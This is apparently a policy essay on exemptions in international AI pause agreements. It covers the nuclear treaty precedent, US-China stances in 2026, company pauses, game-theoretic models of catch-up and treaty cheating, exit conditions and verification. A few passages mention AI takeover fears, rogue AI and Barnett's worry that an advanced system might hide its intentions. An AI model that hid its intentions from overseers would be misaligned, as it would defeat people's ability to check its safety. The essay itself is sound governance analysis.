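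The leader's ability to get this deal depends on whether the follower believes its threat to refuse. The leader would gain 7 from a rule that binds both, so the follower might hold out for one. A leader that thinks the dangers are exaggerated gains much less from any rule and can refuse more easily. A government that worries less about AI therefore has more power to demand an exemption.

A rule that binds both still favours the leader a little, because the follower has to stop catching up. That loss is only 1 in the table, which assumes that the follower had little chance of overtaking. If the follower expected to be ahead in a few years, it might lose 7 from a freeze, which would bring its total down to −1, and it would refuse. The Brussels Times explains China's reluctance in much this way. China seems to be narrowing the gap in models and is adding electricity generation much faster than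 the United States, so a slowdown now would limit it just as its advantages began to show.

Exemptions probably become easier to obtain as more parties join. If one of 50 countries wants a carve-out that gives it 40 points and takes one point from each of the others, the carve-out causes a net loss of nine points. But that country will make it the main demand of its delegation, while each of the others has only one point at stake and favours of its own to ask. Companies lobbying for a threshold just above the size of their next model have the same advantage over the public.

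### Precedents in law

The clearest precedent for exempting particular states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members give up nuclear weapons under Article II and accept international safeguards on their nuclear material under Article III. In exchange, Article IV supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

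Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both hold and conclude disarmament negotiations, but thirty years later all five recognized nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. The other members had some leverage in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out. They used it to obtain further promises on disarmament and then agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

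The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date gave countries that had already tested a nuclear device permanent legal status as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first exploded a device in 1974, could join only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons did benefit, since most of their neighbours were bound too. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including Israel, which does not confirm that it does.

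An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by exempting, say, every state whose laboratories had trained a model above a certain size by a cutoff date. Negotiators would be wise to choose a date in the past, as the nuclear treaty did, because a future date would lead states to rush to qualify.

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, exempt national-security and defence work rather than particular countries. Under Article 3 of the convention, members need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The AI Act's exclusion partly reflects the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The exclusion no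 longer applies to a military system once someone uses it for civilian or police work.

These clauses apply equally to all member states, but a state that can build or buy advanced systems gains much more from them than one that cannot. They also favour governments over the people and companies they govern, because a defence ministry is exempt from duties that a bank or hospital must meet. The two laws are weaker evidence about how exemptions affect a race to develop AI, since neither limits how fast anyone may develop it.

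Amir thinks that red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels carry over from nuclear controls to AI but enforcement does not, because inspectors can examine a cascade of centrifuges but cannot examine a model in the same way. He writes that within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. He may be too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which need big, conspicuous data centres, but algorithms and skilled people are harder to inspect than uranium.

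An exemption would probably also be worth more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is useful mainly as a threat, which works only if others know about it, whereas AI is useful in secret too. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a dialogue held after the Hugging Face break-in, includes this point from antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Unlike a warhead, a frontier model may help build its successor, so an exempt state could pull further ahead every month. AI also improves gradually, with no event like a nuclear test to mark who qualifies, so any qualifying line would be arbitrary, and more developers would cross it each year as training became cheaper.

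### Positions in 2026

No government has yet had to bargain over an exemption from a slowdown, because neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his first essay. He called the warnings exaggerated and said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. Later that month, in a phone call that a conference audience could hear, Trump told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax.

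He softened a little in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told CBS he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He added that China had no guardrails. That is wrong as a general statement, because China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, though those rules do not govern the pace of frontier development. On 19 November he again promised to block anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He seems to have become more open to safeguards but not to a slowdown.

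Chinese officials and state media objected to Amodei's plan because he paired pacing with export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September. The state-run Global Times had already called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook, according to the same article. Yet the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety is supposed to look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

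President Xi promotes open-source AI and help for developing countries. In July he warned that unequal access could create new "historical injustices", and the same month China set up an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation built around open-source models. One would expect a country that trails in AI to favour sharing over a freeze, though Xi may also believe in sharing.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Brussels Times noted that Xi did not agree to slow down. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing plans to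 exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

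Amir recommended a human veto over lethal force and a crisis line because a country benefits from each whatever its rival does. A general, for example, does not want his own machines to start a war by themselves. Exemptions are hardly an issue for such agreements, since nobody gains much by staying out. A slowdown is harder because each side's sacrifice is worth less if the other carries on.

The companies are split over Amodei's call. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang resisted it. The Brussels Times attributes the split to commercial as well as philosophical reasons. A chip seller loses sales if its customers slow down. The model companies are under pressure from cheap Chinese competition. American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, fell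 from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in the year to the autumn. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens (word fragments), compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, so their share of revenue is much larger than their share of traffic.

Commercial position does not fully explain who supports a freeze. Musk's xAI had less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the theory that leading companies favor a freeze predicts that he would side with Zuckerberg. He instead agreed with Amodei in a social media post, though the post committed him to nothing.

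### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so his competitors would have to catch up at their own expense. Karpf also doubts that Amodei sees the danger as very urgent, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Altman, by contrast, said he would put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission. He also told them to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", given how much they might have to pay if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

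The Internet Governance Project is also suspicious of Anthropic's call for a pause, but it does not accuse the company of seeking protection from competitors. In June, writing about an earlier Anthropic proposal, it argued that a moratorium would need every government and every AI firm to take part, that each would have a strong reason to defect, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. Its main fear is that treating AI as a weapon will strengthen the national-security agencies. It cites the example of encryption, which the US government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep from civilians in its strong forms.

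All of this could be true even if Amodei is sincere, and Karpf himself thinks he is. Economists call the general pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", from Bruce Yandle's 1983 account of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their competitors for a day. The Baptists could still be right about drink even though the bootleggers profited.

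A better test than motive is whether Anthropic would want each measure even if AI posed no danger. It would surely want tighter export controls and a ban on distillation, and probably a common pace for American companies while it was ahead of them. Its six-week delay to pretraining and its hold on new general releases are different, because Anthropic loses time and income that its competitors keep. But these measures are small, and Anthropic can end them when it likes. On this evidence, the plan contains some real sacrifice and a good deal of self-interest. Sacks's point about liability is a weaker criticism than he intended. The law makes companies pay for the harm they cause so that they will be careful, and a company that slows down for that reason is taking the care the law is meant to encourage.

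Control depends less on sincerity than on who sets the limits afterwards. Karpf wants government to set them, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively. This would stop Anthropic from writing its own rules, but it would also give officials more discretion over whom to pursue, which can lead to selective enforcement.

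### Leicht's case against a pause

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in "Press Play To Continue" that even people who care mostly about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thinks a pause would trade the fairly good conditions under which AI is now developing for unknown ones. At present, he says, several developers compete, democracies control the supply chain, and there is no large stock of idle chips that could enable a sudden jump in capability.

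Leicht also thinks that the pause campaigners could realistically win would be a bad one. Much of the public anger at AI has little to do with human extinction, and a law that satisfied it might stop American data centres but leave out export controls and limits on what companies do internally. Those omissions would exempt foreign developers and part of the work inside American companies. He would begin with transparency and outside audits, then add narrow measures for any remaining dangers.

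A critic who supports a pause replied that the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the situation, and that Leicht treats it as drawing a new situation at random. The critic does not think idle chips matter much compared with the acceleration that would come from removing humans from AI research. The critic also argues that competition among several developers drives the race, and that who wins hardly matters if it ends in extinction. One purpose of audits, the critic adds, is to discover whether a system is too dangerous, and Leicht does not explain what to do if it is.

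Leicht answered that a pause would affect who builds advanced AI and how, as well as when. Investors funded the data centres because they expected growth, and he does not expect the companies' present finances to survive a halt. Some chips would go to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible, so determined groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways designed to escape the pause. Governments might succeed first, and the new methods might not depend on a supply chain that democracies control. If he is right, the pause itself would lead to exempt developers. This is plausible, but he cannot say how long it would take to find another method, and a pause that ended before then would have served its purpose.

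The critic and Leicht also disagree about whether a one-sided pause could pass. The critic expects the American national-security establishment to oppose it strongly, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international pause instead. Leicht finds this scenario far too specific, because it requires a movement strong enough to overcome every other obstacle and security officials strong enough to delay that movement for months or years while they negotiate abroad.

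Events so far partly support both Leicht and the critic. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centres that would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Leicht expected a popular pause to lack export controls, but this one includes them, at least before Congress starts bargaining over it. The critic seems right that Trump would resist a one-sided pause, but also predicted that he would try to negotiate an international one instead, which he has not done so far. The bad pause Leicht describes would probably require either a different president or an incident serious enough to change Trump's mind.

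### Would political operators capture the law?

antra is more pessimistic than Leicht and does not think that a good pause law could exist. The author of the dialogue began it as a supporter of a pause and came out more wary. antra expects regulation after a serious incident, whether or not anyone has planned it, and expects it to be bad. Industries that fear disruption would use the law to protect themselves. Skilled lobbyists would pull it towards whatever paid best, and politicians would discard the careful parts of any prepared plan when those parts became inconvenient. antra also thinks that politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift. Developers could foresee this, and would have more reason to evade the pause from the start.

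On this account, evasion would be easier than it looks. Few people outside the frontier companies now do serious research on better training methods, because they assume those companies will find them first. If the law stopped those companies, the same research would become worth doing elsewhere, on chips that nobody tracks. antra guesses that limits on training new models could last three or four years at most before somebody defected. The figure isn't based on a calculation, but Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, expected a US–China deal without global enforcement to last only a couple of years. They concluded that enforcement must be global, while antra concluded that nobody should attempt such limits.

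The AI executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 was weaker than earlier options, which is a small piece of evidence about what happens to AI rules in Washington. Officials had considered an approval system like the one for medicines, and a review period of 90 days. The final order had a voluntary review of up to 30 days, which pleased people who favour market-led development. This does not show that lobbyists wrote the order, since Trump dislikes AI regulation anyway.

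antra presents a pause as a bad bet. Suppose, optimistically, that an incident has an even chance of producing a good law. The other half of the time, the result is a bad law that permanently damages the prospects for alignment, and antra asks who would rationally accept those odds. The author replied that political operators are even more likely to ruin the law if nobody has prepared one, and that Plan A is a reasonable draft. This is a fair answer, because antra also expects regulation to come. The choice is then between a law that somebody prepared and one that Congress writes in a panic.

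The value of betting on an imperfect law also depends on what would happen without it, and the two disagree about both what is likely and which outcomes would be good. antra expects serious incidents with or without a law, but counts some futures in which humans lose power as good, provided that life and a diversity of minds survive. Someone who does not share that view has more to lose from continuing at full speed, and so more reason to take a chance on the law.

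antra claims to need only one of the objections to be right for a pause to be infeasible. That sets the bar too high. The nuclear treaty has five exempt members, several holdouts, one announced withdrawal and a disarmament duty that its strongest members have not fulfilled, and it still seems to have helped keep the number of nuclear powers low. antra's answer is that treaties usually reduce secret violations without ending them, and that for AI this is not enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much a small hidden project could achieve while the large ones were stopped, and nobody knows that yet.

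Congress could more simply address the worry that a pause would never be lifted by writing an expiry date into the law, so that the pause would end unless Congress voted to continue it. Exempt and bound parties would then get another chance to bargain, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 before they made it permanent.

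## How the lead changes during a slowdown and after it

A developer not bound by a pause can bargain harder when the pause comes up for renewal if it has gained on the bound developers in the meantime. How much it gains depends on the initial lead, how much the bound developers slow down, and how much of its own progress came from copying them.

### A first calculation

If a leader bound by the slowdown is L months ahead and moves at speed s, while an exempt follower moves at speed f, the gap shrinks by f − s months every month, and the follower catches up after L/(f − s) months. A speed of 1 is the normal pace. In an invented example, the leader starts four months ahead and the follower moves at the normal pace. The follower catches up in eight months if the leader moves at half speed and in four months if the leader stops.

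The formula treats the follower's speed as fixed, but a follower that copies the leader slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. Writers in Lawfare call AI knowledge "leaky" and argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Suppose the follower starts four months behind and half of its initial speed comes from copying, with that half shrinking in proportion to the gap. Once the gap has closed to two months, the follower moves at three-quarters of its initial speed. Four months into a full pause it is still almost a month behind, and it draws level after about 5.5 months.

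| Leader's speed | Follower does all its own research | Half the follower's initial speed is copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | level after 4 months | level after 5.5 months |
| 0.25 | level after 5.3 months | level after 8.8 months |
| 0.5 | level after 8 months | never quite level; the gap halves every 5.5 months |
| 0.75 | level after 16 months | never level; the gap settles at 2 months |

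In the third row, the leader moves at half speed, which is exactly as fast as the follower can move through its own research, so the follower closes in on the leader but doesn't pass it. The follower's speed with nothing to copy therefore matters most in a long slowdown.

How the lead over China changes depends heavily on chips. Anthropic, which has an interest in export controls, warns that a Chinese victory would come "on the back of American compute". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules campaigners propose would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. A pause would have a much larger effect. *America First*, an article prompted by the employees' statement of July 2026, asks whether the United States could pace progress alone. The table suggests that it could, but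 only if American progress stays faster than China's independent pace, which nobody has measured well.

### An exempt project in the leader's own country

An exempt government project that starts with the companies' best model has no catching up to do. If it runs at full speed while the companies run at half speed, after a year it will have made 12 months of progress to their six, putting it six months ahead. If the companies paused completely, it would be 12 months ahead. Secrecy would also stop the companies from copying the project, although the project could still learn from them.

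The government project might not reach full speed. In the November 2026 model described below, quadrupling research compute is assumed to only double the speed of progress. On that assumption, a project with a quarter of a leading company's research compute would run at half speed and only keep pace with the slowed companies. It would also need researchers, most of whom work for the companies and might not want to move.

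However, the slowdown itself could solve the chip problem. By the same rule, a company that drops to half speed has cut its research compute by three-quarters. If OpenAI had been using half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, such a cut would have freed about 640,000, more than xAI's whole stock on the lower estimate. A policy that made companies slow down but let them rent out the spare chips could supply the exempt project with most of the chips it lacked.

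### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the fading of copying into a general formula. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper asks how long a pause between two rival countries could hold. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. In the illustration above, copying closes an eighth of the gap each month and equals own research at the start. That gives ln(2)/0.125, or about 5.5 months.

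For the two countries, Gan borrows two guesses from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is four to eight months behind and that it would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. If both are right, copying has to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's initial speed for a six-month lead to last 12 months. The figure is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Gan derives these percentages from the guesses, not from measurements of Chinese AI.

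The full model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Covering that distance takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so the first half takes about 15 months and the second half three. The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month by copying. Its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed.

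Against a follower this weak, the leader could stay ahead by using just 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the gap would shrink almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to respond to a surprise. If the leader used only 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its size. Gan tests versions of the AI Futures Project's rules against a follower that keeps racing. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 per cent, which reflects the scenario's pessimistic inputs. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the chance to 97 per cent, and a lag on the models used for research raises it to 87 per cent. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work lower it to 41 per cent. The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly late on, when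 models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up and adds a second dangerous programme.

That ranking depends on assuming that the first country to finish makes the other's programme harmless. If both programmes run to completion instead, the risk is 99 per cent under both the race and the ceiling, and 97 per cent under the lag. It is still lower under the compute shares, at 86 per cent.

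Measures against copying would delay the follower more than chip controls would. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. This difference follows from the assumption that copying supplies most of the follower's progress, so it is a weak argument against chip controls if that assumption is in doubt.

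### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each has to worry that the other is secretly carrying on. Gan models this as a game. The leader proposes a level of monitoring that both countries would pay for. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. A country that detects cheating in time can restart its own programme.

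In this model, each of two countries gets 1 point for surviving, and another 4 points go to whoever controls the technology. The countries split those 4 points equally if both pause or both race, but a country that cheats successfully on a pause takes all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one races and 40 per cent if both do. After development costs, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6, so without monitoring both would cheat.

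Monitoring changes this because a country that catches its rival cheating in time will restart, since that gives it 1 point instead of 0.6. The rival then gets 1 point too. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because the expected score from cheating is then about 2.5 points (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2).

To catch cheating in time, inspectors have to find it before the follower reaches the leader's frozen position. A secret programme that starts when the pause begins takes 12 months to get there. But both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later runs faster and catches up in less time. Inspectors then have to find it sooner, which makes inspection more expensive.

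| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement to each country, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1 point, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches to racing at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

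A 32 per cent chance of detection means that a cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. In the game, this is acceptable because a rational government would not try, but few defence ministries would tolerate that risk. To hold the chance of an undetected breakout to 10 per cent, the countries would need about 0.19 findings per month from the start. This is more than three times the rate they are willing to accept, so they would not sign.

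### What the 18.9 months depends on

Gan calls the date a conditional boundary and does not present it as an estimate of how long a treaty would last. He varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
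| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| The leader's cheating also gets easier as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower does more of its own research (27 per cent of the leader's speed, not 13) | 8.0 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The follower in the main example looks too weak. It does research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which by Gan's rule takes only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. American laboratories probably have 10 to 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, so the same rule would put Chinese research at 25 to 32 per cent of the American speed. In the row for 27 per cent, which falls in that range, the agreement holds for only eight months. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months,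 and the agreement would never start at the assumed monitoring cost.

Gan counts a breakout as successful, and the leader's position as lost, once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. This definition is also open to question. In the same simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. As Gan acknowledges, being overtaken for a while is disastrous only if the follower can use its temporary lead decisively, for example by disabling the leader's data centres. If the goal is to finish first, the follower's cheating achieves little and the timing matters much less.

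The game's risks are milder than those in the rest of the paper. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible until safety research makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. If chips accumulate while capability stands still, a secret programme gets faster, whatever values one gives to survival and control. An agreement that limited the growth of compute as well as its use would slow this trend, and in this model a fixed stock of research capacity would stop it. An exemption for military projects would speed it up, because inspectors could not report work that the agreement allowed, and each country would have to assume that the other's programme was already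 running.

### The company pauses of 2026

Several American companies paused some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused all training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

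Their rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and DeepSeek released a test version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's best model both scored 53 on 7 September. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 led with 58.

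OpenAI's September pause cannot explain any lead Anthropic gained with Opus 5.5. Companies prepare a release over months, and Opus 5.5 came out only two days after the 20 September incident that led OpenAI to stop. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting its August hold. Anthropic had also been pausing some work that summer, so we cannot cleanly compare a company that paused with one that did not. Any loss from a few weeks without training would show up in later models, where it would be hard to separate from differences in chips, staff and luck.

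### Deciding when to lift the limits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit*, a workshop paper by Lennart Finke (2026), considers how a treaty should end. Finke imagines NATO's members and China agreeing on a ceiling for training compute and raising it in steps as they meet certain conditions. He looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

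He grades seven ways of deciding when to relax the limits. He gives the most weight to whether the condition tracks the real danger, then to whether it leaves states free to change their minds, then to how easy it is to verify, and last to precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set | medium | low | high | medium |
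| A fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| No serious AI incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| A global AI project exists | medium | low | high | low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | not graded | high | not graded | medium |

Several conditions for ending a pause give somebody a hidden veto. If the limits stay until a global project exists, and the project must include a particular country, that country can prolong the pause by staying out. Somebody who wanted the pause to continue could also cause AI incidents on purpose. An expert council might be harder to manipulate, but its members could weigh the risks of unemployment or rogue AI differently from the governments that appointed them.

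Finke combines several of the options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

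The notice period is meant to protect the members' lead. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have that long to respond. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

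Four months may be too long by the end of a five-year pause. If research capacity kept doubling every year, as in Gan's example, the follower would need only about a month to reach the leader's frozen position. Notice would still let everyone restart together, but only if the departing country waited until the notice period ended.

### Restarting with more chips

Developers can also prepare for a fixed end date. Finke warns that companies confident the pause will expire could spend it getting ready to expand, and that the treaty might need further limits to stop them. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against pausing, partly because she expected a realistic pause to leave out hardware, so chips would keep improving while training was paused. The price-performance of AI chips had been doubling about every 2.5 years, and at that rate the same AI would be 16 times faster after ten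 years. If the limits then ended all at once, she argued, one or a few AI systems might quickly become far more capable and gain immense power.

By Gan's numbers, if compute doubled every six months, a three-year pause would end with 64 times as much compute, and research would restart at eight times its earlier speed. A development that would have taken 18 months before the pause would take about 3.6 months. Restarting one month before a rival would then be worth eight months of progress at the old pace.

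The jump would be much smaller if companies stopped expanding. At the rate Belrose cites, three years of better chips would provide only about 2.3 times as much compute for the same money, and research would restart roughly 1.5 times as fast. Gan lists the assumption of steady growth as a limitation, because a pause could change how much companies invest. But growth would probably not stop altogether, because customers would still want to use existing models. A shorter pause would also produce a smaller jump. Even at Gan's rate, compute would grow by only about 17 per cent over six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay.

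One reply to Belrose is to lift the limits in steps, as Finke suggests. Belrose anticipated this but thought it would only partly solve the problem, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Her first objection is right, but a major purpose of the steps is to slow the jump so that rivals and regulators have more time to react.

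Another reply is that researchers would use the pause to make the restart safer. In Gan's model, this benefit outweighs the jump. A mutual pause of 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and a pause of 24 months reduces it to 7 per cent. But if the second country still poses a danger after the first one finishes, the chance is 79 per cent even with a 24-month pause. Gan also assumes that safety research would continue at its normal rate without better models to study, which Belrose denies.

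A follower exempt from the pause might overtake the leader during it, but lose the lead afterwards if the leader restarted with a much larger stock of chips. The main concern is an exempt project that could also use the leader's chips, most likely a government project in the leader's own country.

### Pauses that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, worried that a pause might not end. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly soon. But Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out, and the United States has built few reactors since 1990, although they remain legal.

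Barnett thought AI would follow the nuclear pattern because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Chips also accumulate during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the bigger the jump when it ends. This gives a government more reason to extend the pause again, and each extension would seem cautious on its own.

He also thought a long pause would become harder to enforce. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, cost roughly $1 million in 2023. As chips and methods improve, many more groups could afford to train a dangerous model. Stopping them for decades would probably take a world authority with intrusive surveillance powers, and that authority would control AI more completely than any company does now.

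A reader replied that countries would abandon a pause before accepting a global police state, so a pause adds little to the risk of one. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies. The reader's point seems stronger, because Barnett's figure shows that such governments are common, but not that they could agree to form a single one. If the reader is right, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever, and when it collapsed, everyone would have more chips than before.

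Another participant argued that governments could permit particular kinds of AI during a moratorium as researchers showed them to be safe. This would reduce the harm from a long pause, and so would the slow spread of existing models. The guest in a podcast that Tom Reed summarises describes a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use the models it already has. Barnett counted delayed cures and lost prosperity among the main harms, but existing models would probably deliver only some of those cures and some of that prosperity.

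The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom mainly considers the interests of people alive now, who will die of age or disease if nothing changes. Under many of his assumptions, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A partial slowdown on that schedule would restrict some developers just when extra months of work would be most valuable to an exempt rival.

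Whether a pause becomes indefinite may depend on what happens if the parties deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the members extend them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so its limits would stay in force if the parties disagreed. The rule also affects who gains from causing a deadlock, since an exempt state benefits if the pause continues and the state with the most idle chips benefits if it ends.

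## Checking compliance when some sites and states are exempt

Parties will keep to any of these agreements only while each can tell what the others are doing. Inspectors have to establish where the chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Exemptions make the last task especially hard, because a chip missing from the records may be held lawfully at an exempt military base.

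### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. At a declared data centre, the inspector must confirm that the chips did the work the operator reported, that the rules allowed this work, and that the chips did no other large job. The inspector must also confirm that there is no large undeclared stock of chips elsewhere. A cheater has to beat only one check and will choose the weakest, so one poor check makes the whole system poor, even if the other three are excellent.

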